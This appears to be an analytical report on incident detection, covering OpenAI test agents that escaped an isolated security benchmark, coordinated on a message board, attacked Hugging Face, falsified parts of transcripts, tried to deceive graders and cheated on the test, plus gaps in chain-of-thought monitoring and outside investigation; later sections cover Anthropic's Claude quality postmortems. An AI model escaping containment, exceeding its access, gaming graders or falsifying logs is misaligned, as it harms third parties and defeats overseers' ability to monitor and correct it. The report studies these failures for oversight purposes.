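Chain-of-thought monitors were the best suited to notice the board, but OpenAI did not run them on the evaluations that led to the break-in. Before the incident, it had used them on many of its large training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents. The technical report describes this earlier coverage more narrowly, as focused on internal coding and not on research work. It does not state whether any such monitor covered the training runs in which the agents started the board in May.

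The agents wrote openly about what they were doing, which would have given a chain-of-thought monitor plenty of evidence. One noted that its group had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work and away from its assigned task. Another called an attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" and continued anyway. A few agents looked at the board, judged the activity unethical and refused to take part. OpenAI found that agents sometimes tried to tamper with their outputs or message logs to deceive the programs that graded them, but none of the attempts that it saw altered the logs that its monitors read. It found little sign that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers.

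OpenAI says it runs such tests without its usual classifiers to measure a model's full abilities. This is a reason to switch off safeguards that block actions, but a much weaker reason to switch off a monitor that only reads the transcript and alerts someone, since that doesn't affect the model's score. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in tool-using tests of its more capable models, so it evidently considers monitoring compatible with measuring their full abilities.

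OpenAI's post on the safety of long-running models describes a different project, involving a general-purpose model that could work by itself for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. Monitoring its use by a limited group of employees revealed unwanted behaviour. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, and that testing needs close monitoring and the ability to pause. In the ExploitGym runs, the test itself was the dangerous setting, and there was less monitoring than in everyday coding.

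Pooling could not have made up for this gap, because a shared log contains only what running monitors report. A responder who searched the log on 5 July and found no chain-of-thought alerts might have taken their absence as a good sign. A log that also listed which monitors covered each test would have prevented that mistake, and it might have led someone to ask why the riskiest tests had the least coverage.

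OpenAI's monitoring may also have lacked capacity. According to The News International's *How did OpenAI miss its own agent going rogue?*, four people familiar with OpenAI's testing told Reuters that the company ran several assessments at once, which sometimes produced more data than its monitoring could handle. The same reporting says monitoring systems were sometimes found to be disconnected, although Reuters could not confirm that this was linked to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI replied that the reporting contained "several inaccuracies". The claims come from unnamed people and the August accounts don't confirm them, so they are best treated as possible problems beyond the failure that OpenAI has admitted.

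### The claim of a day's warning

In both August accounts, OpenAI claims that the chain-of-thought monitoring it had since deployed would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In October it gave results from replaying the recorded activity with its newer monitors switched on. In the replay, Business Today reports, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before the breach.

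The length of the warning depends on which escape OpenAI counts. According to its chronology, the agents regained internet access at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, and data first leaked from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July, more than three days later. Thirty hours before that leak is late on 9 July, and OpenAI places a second escape on that night. If the replay counts from the second escape, the system would have raised the alarm quickly for an escape that came almost two days after the agents got back online.

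OpenAI conducted this retrospective test on itself, and Diario TI points out that the company has published no independent validation of it. OpenAI explains that during its investigation it used hindsight to make its monitor better at recognising the kinds of behaviour that had occurred in the incident. The improvement is sensible, but if it carried over to the deployed system, the replay tested the monitor on behaviour it had already been adjusted to recognise. A replay of one incident can also show only that the monitor detects that incident, not how often it would flag harmless runs.

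Evidence from live use is mixed. The breach that OpenAI's monitors flagged within 15 minutes in September is better evidence than any replay, because nobody knew beforehand that it would happen. But a review that OpenAI disclosed the same month found other cases of unauthorised internet access that had gone undetected, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times article. Later models may also be harder to monitor. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September, the American senator Richard Blumenthal notes that the company called its newer model GPT-6 Astra "less monitorable" at its launch (Blumenthal, 2026).

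The largest difficulty is that a page only warns staff, who must still decide whether to act. An alert on 9 or 10 July would have come after people at OpenAI had received all three warnings, and the on-call staff who received the June alert had investigated it and let the run continue. The replay can measure when the system would have paged someone, but not what that person would have decided. A page that quoted the agents' own words about attacking another company would have been more alarming than one about port scanning, but OpenAI's claim still depends on its staff responding differently as well as on the monitor. The company has since revised its rules for escalating warnings.

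### Warnings from employees

Some employees had raised concerns about monitoring before the agents escaped. The New York Times reported in September 2026 that two of them had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures as a result. They also said colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, including about weaknesses in the kind of software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety.

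Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, told the newspaper that the company takes security reports seriously and has internal channels for them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" and said OpenAI had slowed some of its development and was strengthening security in research and testing. DT Next's version of the article contains no denial of the email exchange.

The reporting deserves some weight because the journalists saw the messages rather than relying only on the employees' memories. But they quote little of the text, and the employees are anonymous, so readers can't tell how specific the warnings were. An email that named ExploitGym and asked for a chain-of-thought monitor would be far more damaging to OpenAI than a general complaint about security. The newspaper also discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

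If the account is accurate, a shared log would have done little here. The emails described a missing safeguard rather than something an agent had done, so they were not anomaly reports. They also reached executives with the authority to act, who already had all the information the employees could give them and decided that the release date mattered more than the request. At most, a log would have helped the employees argue their case again. By July, they could have supported their warning about possible harm with actual incidents involving a message board, forbidden internet access and a compromised package service.

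An outside researcher described similar trouble in getting a report to the right people. In September, the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies privacy and security risks, reported a flaw that exposed ChatGPT users' private conversations on a compromised device. Its analyst Patrick Wardle said the report languished in OpenAI's official programme until he contacted friends at the company and its chief information security officer, who were all responsive. OpenAI then fixed the flaw. It had nothing to do with the agents in July, but Wardle's account shows that a report could stall in the formal channel until its author contacted the right people directly.

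Critics blamed the company's priorities for these episodes. Joshua Saxe, the chief technology officer of the security firm Abundant Security, told the newspaper that OpenAI had focused more on beating competitors than on securing its infrastructure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who now leads a research nonprofit, blamed both "very bad security" and careless training, though he added that other AI companies were not much better. If they are right, new tools for sharing reports would not fix the main problem, because a company in a hurry can ignore a shared log as easily as an email. But haste doesn't explain everything, since OpenAI took a widely used research service offline on 5 July within hours of finding a compromise. At least some of its staff were therefore willing to interrupt work when they recognised the danger.

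### "Could have" and "should have"

OpenAI's August technical report says that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The company's blog post, published the same day, makes the stronger claim that they "should have". The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* quotes the "could have" wording and calls the company's verdict "careful". IANS quotes "should have" but attributes it to the report rather than the blog post.

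"Could have" is true of almost any early signal and doesn't imply that anyone behaved unreasonably, whereas "should have" is an admission that the response fell short. Elsewhere in the blog post, OpenAI goes further and lists weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings among the causes of the incident. In the technical report, it writes instead that it is still reviewing its processes.

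The stronger wording fits the record better. The May team had seen agents on the internet without permission. The June responders had established that the agents were using an improvised message board and moving through a network, in a test that was supposed to keep them isolated. Both observations showed that the isolation had failed, whatever happened next. Hindsight bias is a danger in any inquiry, since a warning looks clearer once everyone knows what followed, but the June responders didn't need to foresee an attack on Hugging Face to recognize that failure.

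### What outsiders have been able to check

Nobody outside OpenAI has published an independent account of the May and June decisions. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the incident, but Blumenthal, citing the New York Times, writes that the company gave them only one week of data and limited their access in other ways. Researchers can learn a great deal from one week of data about how the agents behaved in July, but they can't determine from it who heard about the message board in May.

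The sequence of warnings may also be incomplete. In September, researchers reported finding nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents used the site as another message board, which Fortune (2026) compared to the one in the package service. According to Blumenthal's letter, the researchers suggest that OpenAI knew about the site by June and cut off access to it. This is not established, and Blumenthal asks OpenAI about it in the letter. If it is true, someone at the company knew that agents were using a second board at about the time on-call staff were deciding that the first was no reason to stop a test. The letter also quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while".

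A dispute over dismissals has made it less certain that OpenAI employees will speak up next time. In early October, the company fired three members of its safety and alignment teams, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The three say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Mikita Balesni, one of the three, denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Outsiders can't yet tell which side is right. The former employees also warn that the dismissals have made their old colleagues more afraid to speak. That fear could reduce reporting even if OpenAI had good grounds to fire them.

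California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI, according to TRT Haber's Turkish-language report *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. He argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment without enough oversight. No court has yet tested these allegations. The May sighting and the June decision are directly relevant to them, and the case may make public the tickets and messages that would show who told whom about the board.

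## OpenAI and Hugging Face: how two companies' records were matched

Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in, had evidence that nobody at OpenAI had seen. It knew what the intruder had done on its servers and which credentials (passwords and access keys) were stolen, but not who was responsible. OpenAI stored the transcripts and messages of the agents responsible, but its staff did not yet know that those agents had attacked another company. The two companies matched their records on 20 July 2026, a week after the break-in ended, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace some stolen credentials.

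### What Hugging Face detected

According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in its security data, and it found the intrusion by correlating several signals. SANS, a security training organisation, adds that the intruder's early probes produced low-confidence signals, each below the threshold for escalation.

The pooling worked, but slowly. In a post on Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face dates the detection only to "earlier this week", which suggests about 13 July. By then the agents had spent a weekend moving through several of its internal clusters. One of the company's repairs was to page someone within minutes of a serious signal on any day of the week, so thin weekend cover may have contributed to the delay.

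Hugging Face ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the intruder had done. The agents put the events in order, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys, which took hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download. It ran the model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company.

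*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a fuller timeline that Hugging Face published later. It covers about 17,600 actions, in about 6,280 groups, between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from its most detailed record of the attack, the logs that the intruder had left on an outside service it used to run code.

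Hugging Face could not tell from any of this whose agents they were. In its disclosure, it considered that they might be running on a commercial model whose safeguards someone had broken, or on a downloadable model without restrictions. It assumed in both cases that the attack was deliberate, and did not consider that a developer might be testing its own unreleased model. It had noticed that the intruder's software resembled a tool for security research, and SANS reports that the logs were full of benchmark code that looked like malicious software. In hindsight, both clues suggested a test, but they did not show who was running it.

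### From a customer's question to a match

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the disclosure. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did so as a customer that wanted to know whether the intrusion had affected its data. Hugging Face could answer that by checking which customers' data the intruder had reached, so neither company had a reason to compare evidence about the intruder. Hugging Face's public post also did not list any machine names or accounts that OpenAI could have looked for in its own logs.

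The alert of 19 July led OpenAI's responders to the ExploitGym test, but they had nothing yet that connected it with Hugging Face. While investigating an earlier run of the same test, they found that agents had stored a file on the platform of another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The file led them to a single account there, which agents had used from 9 to 13 July to store credentials and other material, some of it from Hugging Face.

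The responders preserved the files before removing them from public view. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials in the files and contacted the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. It also reported that during its investigation it had found the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's package service and the same Organization 1 account.

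| Shared identifier | Where OpenAI found it | Where Hugging Face found it | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Hugging Face credentials | Files preserved from the outside account | Credentials it had already replaced | Two intruders found the same leaked credentials |
| The Organization 1 account | Its trace of an earlier test run | Its investigation of the intrusion | Two intruders used the same account, whose credential was public |
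| The hostname of the package service | Its own network | Its investigation of the intrusion | Very few, because the service belonged to OpenAI |

OpenAI treats the credentials as evidence only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident, and the hostname and account as further support. This caution is reasonable because the agents had found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, where anyone else could have found them. OpenAI does not say whether the two replaced credentials were among those 14. Hugging Face was also replacing some credentials purely as a precaution.

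*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, describes Hugging Face's reply as the moment when OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. OpenAI had made a routine request, as any security team should on finding another company's stolen keys, and had not asked whether its agents were responsible. The request succeeded because it named particular credentials that Hugging Face could look up. It also depended on the decision to preserve the files. If responders had deleted them, the match would have had to wait for other evidence.

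In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and acknowledged that Hugging Face had already begun containing and reconstructing the attack. OpenAI did discover the agents' activity on its own network, but it linked that activity to Hugging Face only after Hugging Face replied.

### Why descriptions had not been enough

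The two companies had described the same agents in very different terms. Hugging Face wrote about a swarm of AI agents that entered through its data processing, while OpenAI's alert concerned unusual requests about user accounts and permissions. Both descriptions were accurate, but searching one company's reports for the other's terms would have found little.

Even a reader with both descriptions would have had weak evidence. Suppose that on 17 July an analyst at OpenAI had put the chance that its agents were responsible at 1 in 100. If Hugging Face's description fitted OpenAI's tests perfectly but also fitted one in five other intrusions by AI agents, its likelihood ratio would be 5, and the probability would rise to about 5%. If the hostname was certain to appear in Hugging Face's evidence when OpenAI's agents were responsible, and had a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing otherwise, finding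 it there would raise the probability to 99.8%. These figures are invented, but a private machine name really is much stronger evidence than a description, because very few unrelated events can share the name, while thousands can fit the description.

Even a 5% chance would have justified searching OpenAI's own logs, since a search takes little effort and missing an attack on another company can allow serious harm. Some OpenAI staff had particular reason to consider the possibility, because they had known since June that agents in a security test were moving through the network. A better message on 17 July would have asked Hugging Face which outside machines and accounts appeared in its evidence. Hugging Face may not have found the hostname by then, so it might not have been able to answer immediately. But agents were still breaking into more of OpenAI's systems on 19 July, and a match even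 one day earlier could have let responders stop them.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

Three outside researchers later pooled a much larger set of records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

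The researchers used the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning to trace messages back to the agents that wrote and read them. To check for gaps, they drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although many transcripts were missing small parts.

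Hugging Face had inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI said the same in July. But when Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning, they found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they feared it would detect their cheating. OpenAI's technical report, published on the same day, still describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. Server logs can't establish motive, so the transcripts are better evidence here, provided the researchers interpreted them correctly.

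That is uncertain because an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the reading and much of the analysis. The researchers delegated this work because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments a model processes), and they used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The model produced well over a thousand pages, and the researchers often had to rely on its conclusions. They warn that it made errors they did not notice for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They found no case in which it lied to them, but they can't rule it out.

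GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. Using it to investigate raises the same problem as building two monitors on one model, since it may overlook or excuse what the investigated agents did. Having another developer's model reread a sample of the transcripts would have been a useful check, especially on the account of motives. The number of messages is less doubtful, because a simple program can count the entries on the board. OpenAI gave an assurance about its monitors' logs, but Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so investigators need to check such records against independent ones.

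### How much access an independent investigation needs

METR had already asked AI companies to log incidents of misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wanted outside researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them. In May 2026 METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, so it did not regard the July attack as isolated. The general case for outside researchers is also strong, because a company that investigates itself chooses which records to examine and has a commercial interest in the result.

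OpenAI granted only part of the access on METR's list.

| What METR wants investigators to have | What OpenAI allowed |
|---|---|
| Use of every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the experimental model behind most of the attack |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts and the main board's messages, but no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
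| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| A judgement on whether the planned fixes address the causes | Outside the agreed scope |

At least one of these limits was sensible, given that the experimental model had just attacked another company. OpenAI stopped all use of the model on 25 July and told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't run it either. However, this also meant that nobody could test whether the model would do the same thing again.

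The limit on dates is harder to defend. OpenAI set the period at 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the data came from 7 July or later, which supports Senator Blumenthal's complaint. The agreed scope also excluded OpenAI's own investigation, the effectiveness of its safeguards and the attacks on its network after 13 July.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. OpenAI allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues say the removals took out nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They took no payment beyond the free credits, but they admit that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their judgements while drafting and editing. They stand by their findings, and they deserve credit for disclosing this pressure, because readers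 could not have seen it otherwise.

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit for the investigators, for which it supplied transcripts chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps and asked for more, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main board. The larger set corrected at least one misunderstanding. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of the agents' project, but learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

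Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, criticises OpenAI for not publishing the instructions it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues don't reproduce them either, but they report that OpenAI told each agent to use only one specified weakness in its target, a detail missing from OpenAI's own account. This shows that the agents were disobeying their instructions rather than interpreting a vague task too freely.

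The investigators were independent, but both of their main datasets came from OpenAI. CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI hired, helped check what the agents had done on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. An outside team with access to both companies' raw records could compare the agents' transcripts with Hugging Face's server logs without relying on either company's choice of material.

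### The population-scale monitoring gap

OpenAI and Hugging Face had only two main sets of records to match. The problem grows when many organisations run agents that affect one another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), calls this the "population-scale monitoring gap": an organisation can fully observe its own agents but not the wider pattern they form with other organisations' agents.

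Suppose 40 firms each run an invoicing agent that relies on the same faulty tool, and each agent sends one duplicate invoice a month. Even if every firm monitors its own agent perfectly, each sees only a single trivial mistake, and nobody sees that the 40 mistakes share a cause.

The July attack fits this definition only loosely, because all the known attackers belonged to OpenAI, which was not fully observing them. It is closer to what Reid and colleagues call a broken attribution chain, in which investigators can't join different organisations' records to reconstruct what happened. Still, the attack shows how little each bystander can see. OpenAI's updates to its July statement list four accounts on four other services that the agents used during the incident. They used one to relay traffic, one to store data and two only to read information. On each service, the activity could have looked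 like a customer logging in.

Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations whose agents share an environment agree to report incidents to one another and build monitoring that combines their data. To make the records easier to join, they propose a shared system for identifying agents and tamper-evident logs that each participant signs cryptographically. Signing a log commits a company to its account of events but does not prove that the account is true.

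These measures depend on organisations having agreed to common rules before anything goes wrong. OpenAI and Hugging Face had no such arrangement for these agents, which were not supposed to reach the internet. Reid and colleagues point out that no operator sits between participants on the open internet to watch all the agents, and that methods for detecting a pattern from partial data are still at an early stage. A company whose agents escape must therefore rely on its own logs and whatever a victim can tell it.

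## Claude in August and September 2025: three faults behind one set of complaints

In August and September 2025, Anthropic received complaints that seemed to describe a single decline in its Claude models but had three separate causes. OpenAI had the opposite difficulty, because nobody there saw that the warnings all concerned one group of agents. Claude was a public product with millions of users. The faults were in the servers and software that run the models, and no agent was working against the people who monitored Claude.

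Anthropic published the main account, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, on 17 September 2025. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual feedback. By late August the complaints were frequent and persistent enough for the company to investigate.

### The three faults

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers use it through Anthropic's own apps and API (which connects developers' programs to the model), or through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

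| | Wrong servers | Corrupted output | Token selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 August | 25 August | 25 or 26 August |
| Hardware | Not named | TPUs | TPUs |
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |
| Share of requests | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Not published | Not published |
| Services | Anthropic's own, and very slightly Amazon's and Google's | Anthropic's API only | Anthropic's API only |
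| Repair | Began 4 September, complete by 18 September | 2 September | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The first fault sent some short Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming feature, which would let the model read up to a million tokens at once. These servers gave worse answers to short requests, and Anthropic does not explain why. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the sharing of traffic among servers, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to these servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share of requests misrouted was twenty times what it had been at the start.

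The second fault was a wrong setting on the TPU servers that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the context. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and a programmer might get code with obvious syntax errors.

Anthropic had noticed one form of the token-selection fault in December 2024 and added a workaround. Claude calculates a probability for each possible next token, then picks one at random from the more likely ones. On TPUs, many chips share this work, and some steps used 16-bit numbers while others used more precise 32-bit numbers. Different steps could therefore rank different tokens as most likely, and the most likely token was sometimes left out of the selection.

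In late August 2025 Anthropic deployed a rewrite that dealt with the mismatch, so it removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a flaw in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. That method should make mistakes only about unlikely tokens, yet for certain models and batch sizes (the number of requests the chips process together) it returned completely wrong results. Anthropic's postmortem dates the deployment to 25 August in one place and 26 August in another, while the company's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), gives 26 August.

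### Why the complaints did not point to one cause

Customers' experience of the same model depended on which service they used. On Bedrock, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Vertex AI it affected fewer than 1 request in 250,000. Neither of the other faults reached those services. A company that used Claude through Vertex AI would have had almost no reason to believe a developer who complained about Anthropic's own API. Developers discussing the postmortem pointed to the difficulty of running one service on three kinds of hardware, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

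Bad answers were spread unevenly even among customers of one service, because routing was "sticky". Once the wrong server had answered a request, it was likely to answer the follow-ups too. Suppose 1,000 users each send 100 messages, and 0.8% of the messages, or 800, go to the wrong server. If chance decided each message separately, about 550 users would get at least one bad answer, and few would get more than two. If each misrouting instead lasted for 20 messages, about 40 users would get all the bad answers and be sure that Claude had broken, while the other 960 would get none and honestly say it was fine. In reality, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

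Ordinary variation hid much of the rest. Suppose users dislike 5% of normal answers and 15% of answers from the wrong servers. When 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the share of disliked answers rises to 5.08%, which nobody would notice. At 16%, it rises to 6.6%, about a third more than usual. The dislike rates are invented, but they show how the fault could last for more than three weeks before complaints jumped. Willison also notes, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, that complaints of this kind often turn out to be unfounded.

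Willison quotes a notice in which Anthropic admitted that Opus 4.1 had given worse answers for 56.5 hours, from 25 to 28 August. The company blamed an upgrade to the software that runs the model, and had since reversed that upgrade for Opus 4.1. The dates and models match those of the corrupted output, so this was probably the same fault. If so, Sonnet 4 kept producing corrupted text for five days after Anthropic had removed the fault from Opus. Anyone who compared the new Sonnet complaints with the Opus notice could have asked whether Sonnet's servers had the same upgrade.

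The status page may have added to the confusion. On 9 September, Anthropic listed the routing fault as resolved, with an end date of 4 September. But according to the postmortem, the company finished deploying the fix to its own platform only by 16 September. Some users who complained between 9 and 16 September may therefore have been describing a fault that Anthropic had publicly declared resolved.

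Other complaints were never explained. *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a blog post by a paying user, describes how Opus 4.1 lost track of a 7,000-word document after 2,000 words. The corrupted output might explain this if it happened between 25 and 28 August, but none of the three faults explains it on any other date. It could have been an ordinary failure on a long document or an undetected fourth fault.

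### The change of 29 August

Anthropic had several kinds of monitor, and each lacked something that would have revealed the cause.

| Monitor | What it had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Bad answers, stray characters, broken code | Any sign of which server or chip had produced the answer |
| Internal evaluations | Scores on set tests | Sensitivity: the scores were noisy, and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes |
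| Release checks | Benchmarks, spot checks and trials on a small "canary" group | A view of faults that grow after release |
| Engineers responsible for load balancing | The time and content of the change | A reason to connect it with the quality of answers |

Negative reports jumped on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change. Anthropic knew both facts but admits that it did not immediately connect them. It had no clear way to match complaints posted online with its recent changes. Only the date linked them, which is weak evidence at a company that changes its systems constantly. In the same week, Anthropic had deployed the two faulty changes to its TPU servers and reversed one of them for Opus. It had also tightened the usage limits on Claude Code, and the blogger suspected that this had something to do with the decline. Outsiders knew about the new limits but not about the load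 balancing, so they suspected the limits.

The load-balancing change was also hard to suspect because the underlying error was more than three weeks older. Short requests were already reaching the wrong servers, and the change only sent more of them there. Reversing the change would have reduced the complaints without fixing the underlying error.

Pooling the complaints was a good way to discover that something was wrong but a poor way to learn what, because weak reports strengthen one another only when they concern the same problem. Once the total had risen, the useful step was to divide the complaints by model, service and starting date. Stray Thai characters from Opus and Sonnet after 25 August would have formed one group, and bad answers from Sonnet 4 since early August another. A complaint that Claude "seems stupid this week" fits every group equally well, so it adds to the total without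 helping to identify a fault.

Anthropic's engineers eventually used complaints in this way. After finding the token-selection fault in Haiku 3.5, they noticed that reports about Opus 3 fitted it too, and reversed the change there on 12 September. They could never reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway. This was sensible because undoing the change had little downside, while leaving a real fault in place could have harmed many users.

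### Privacy and diagnosis

Anthropic's privacy and security controls limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially if the user has not submitted them as feedback. The controls are meant to protect users, but Anthropic acknowledges that they prevented engineers from examining the exchanges they needed to identify or reproduce the faults.

Users could get around this by pressing the thumbs-down button or typing a reporting command in Claude Code. Complaints on social media described the problem without including the conversation, so even prominent ones could be less useful for finding the fault.

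According to *I would like to input sensitive data into free Claude.ai*, an Anthropic help page from July 2025, the company did not train its models on consumers' conversations by default, except those that users submitted as feedback or that were flagged for safety review. According to a later version, *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, when users let Anthropic learn from their chats, the company separates the chats from the users' identities before anyone reviews them, and only a small number of staff have access. Both pages are mainly about training rather than repairs, but their promises are meant for people who want to know who can see what they type. A rule that let engineers read conversations whenever complaints rose would give those people little protection, because some users are always complaining.

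Wider access to conversations might also have helped less than it seems. In early August, an engineer sampling Sonnet 4 requests at random would have had to read about 125 to find one that had gone to the wrong server, and the answer might have looked like an ordinary mistake. A record of which server handled each request would have revealed the misrouting without anyone reading the conversations. To detect the corrupted output, a program could have searched English answers for Thai characters and given engineers only a count.

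The token-selection fault is a stronger argument for access. Engineers needed prompts that triggered it, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Even turning on debugging tools could change the result. More examples from users would probably have shortened the search.

Removing names can also prevent investigators from seeing that one person is repeatedly getting bad answers, because they can't tell which conversations came from the same person. A temporary code for each user would let them link those conversations, at some risk of re-identification.

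### The remedies

Anthropic said it had developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions of a model. It promised to run quality evaluations continuously on live systems and to build tools for investigating users' feedback without weakening their privacy. It also added tests for unexpected characters to its release process and replaced the approximate method of choosing tokens with an exact but slightly less efficient one.

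Live evaluations help because they test the systems that serve customers, where the misrouting happened. But they could still miss small faults. Suppose Anthropic sends 1,000 test prompts a day through its live system and, as in the earlier example, 5% of normal answers and 15% of misrouted ones are bad. On a normal day the test would find about 50 bad answers, and the count would typically vary by about 7 in either direction by chance. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the expected count is 51, which looks normal. If the share stayed at 16% all day, the expected count would be 66, high enough to justify a closer look.

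Sending 1,000 test prompts to each type of server would produce about 50 bad answers on one and 150 on the other. This would reveal the problem on the first day, even if almost no customers were yet affected. Testing each type of server separately can therefore be a better way to detect such a problem than making one overall test larger.

### The same difficulty in 2026

On 23 April 2026, Anthropic published another postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces complaints about Claude Code to three product changes.

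| Dates | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten waits | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April | A bug deleted older reasoning on every turn after a session had been idle for an hour, instead of once | Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| 16 to 20 April | Anthropic told Claude to keep its messages short | Coding quality fell |

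Each change again affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that symptoms varied widely depending on when people used Claude Code and which features they relied on. Anthropic again struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation, and its evaluations again failed to reproduce the faults at first.

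Internal use was also falsely reassuring, because two unrelated experiments, one of them running only inside the company, made the reasoning bug hard to reproduce. The fact that employees had no trouble was weak evidence against the customers who did. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use exactly the same version as the public. It also promised broader evaluations and gradual releases for changes that might reduce quality. Broader evaluations were needed because the instruction to write less had passed several weeks of internal testing before a wider set of evaluations showed a 3% drop on one of them.

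The remedies of 2025 dealt mainly with the servers that run the models, whereas the new faults lay in the product built around the models. The new faults therefore don't mean that those remedies had failed. Anthropic could confirm immediately that its API and servers were working properly. The live checks may have made that possible, although the company does not credit them. It also does not list privacy among the obstacles this time.

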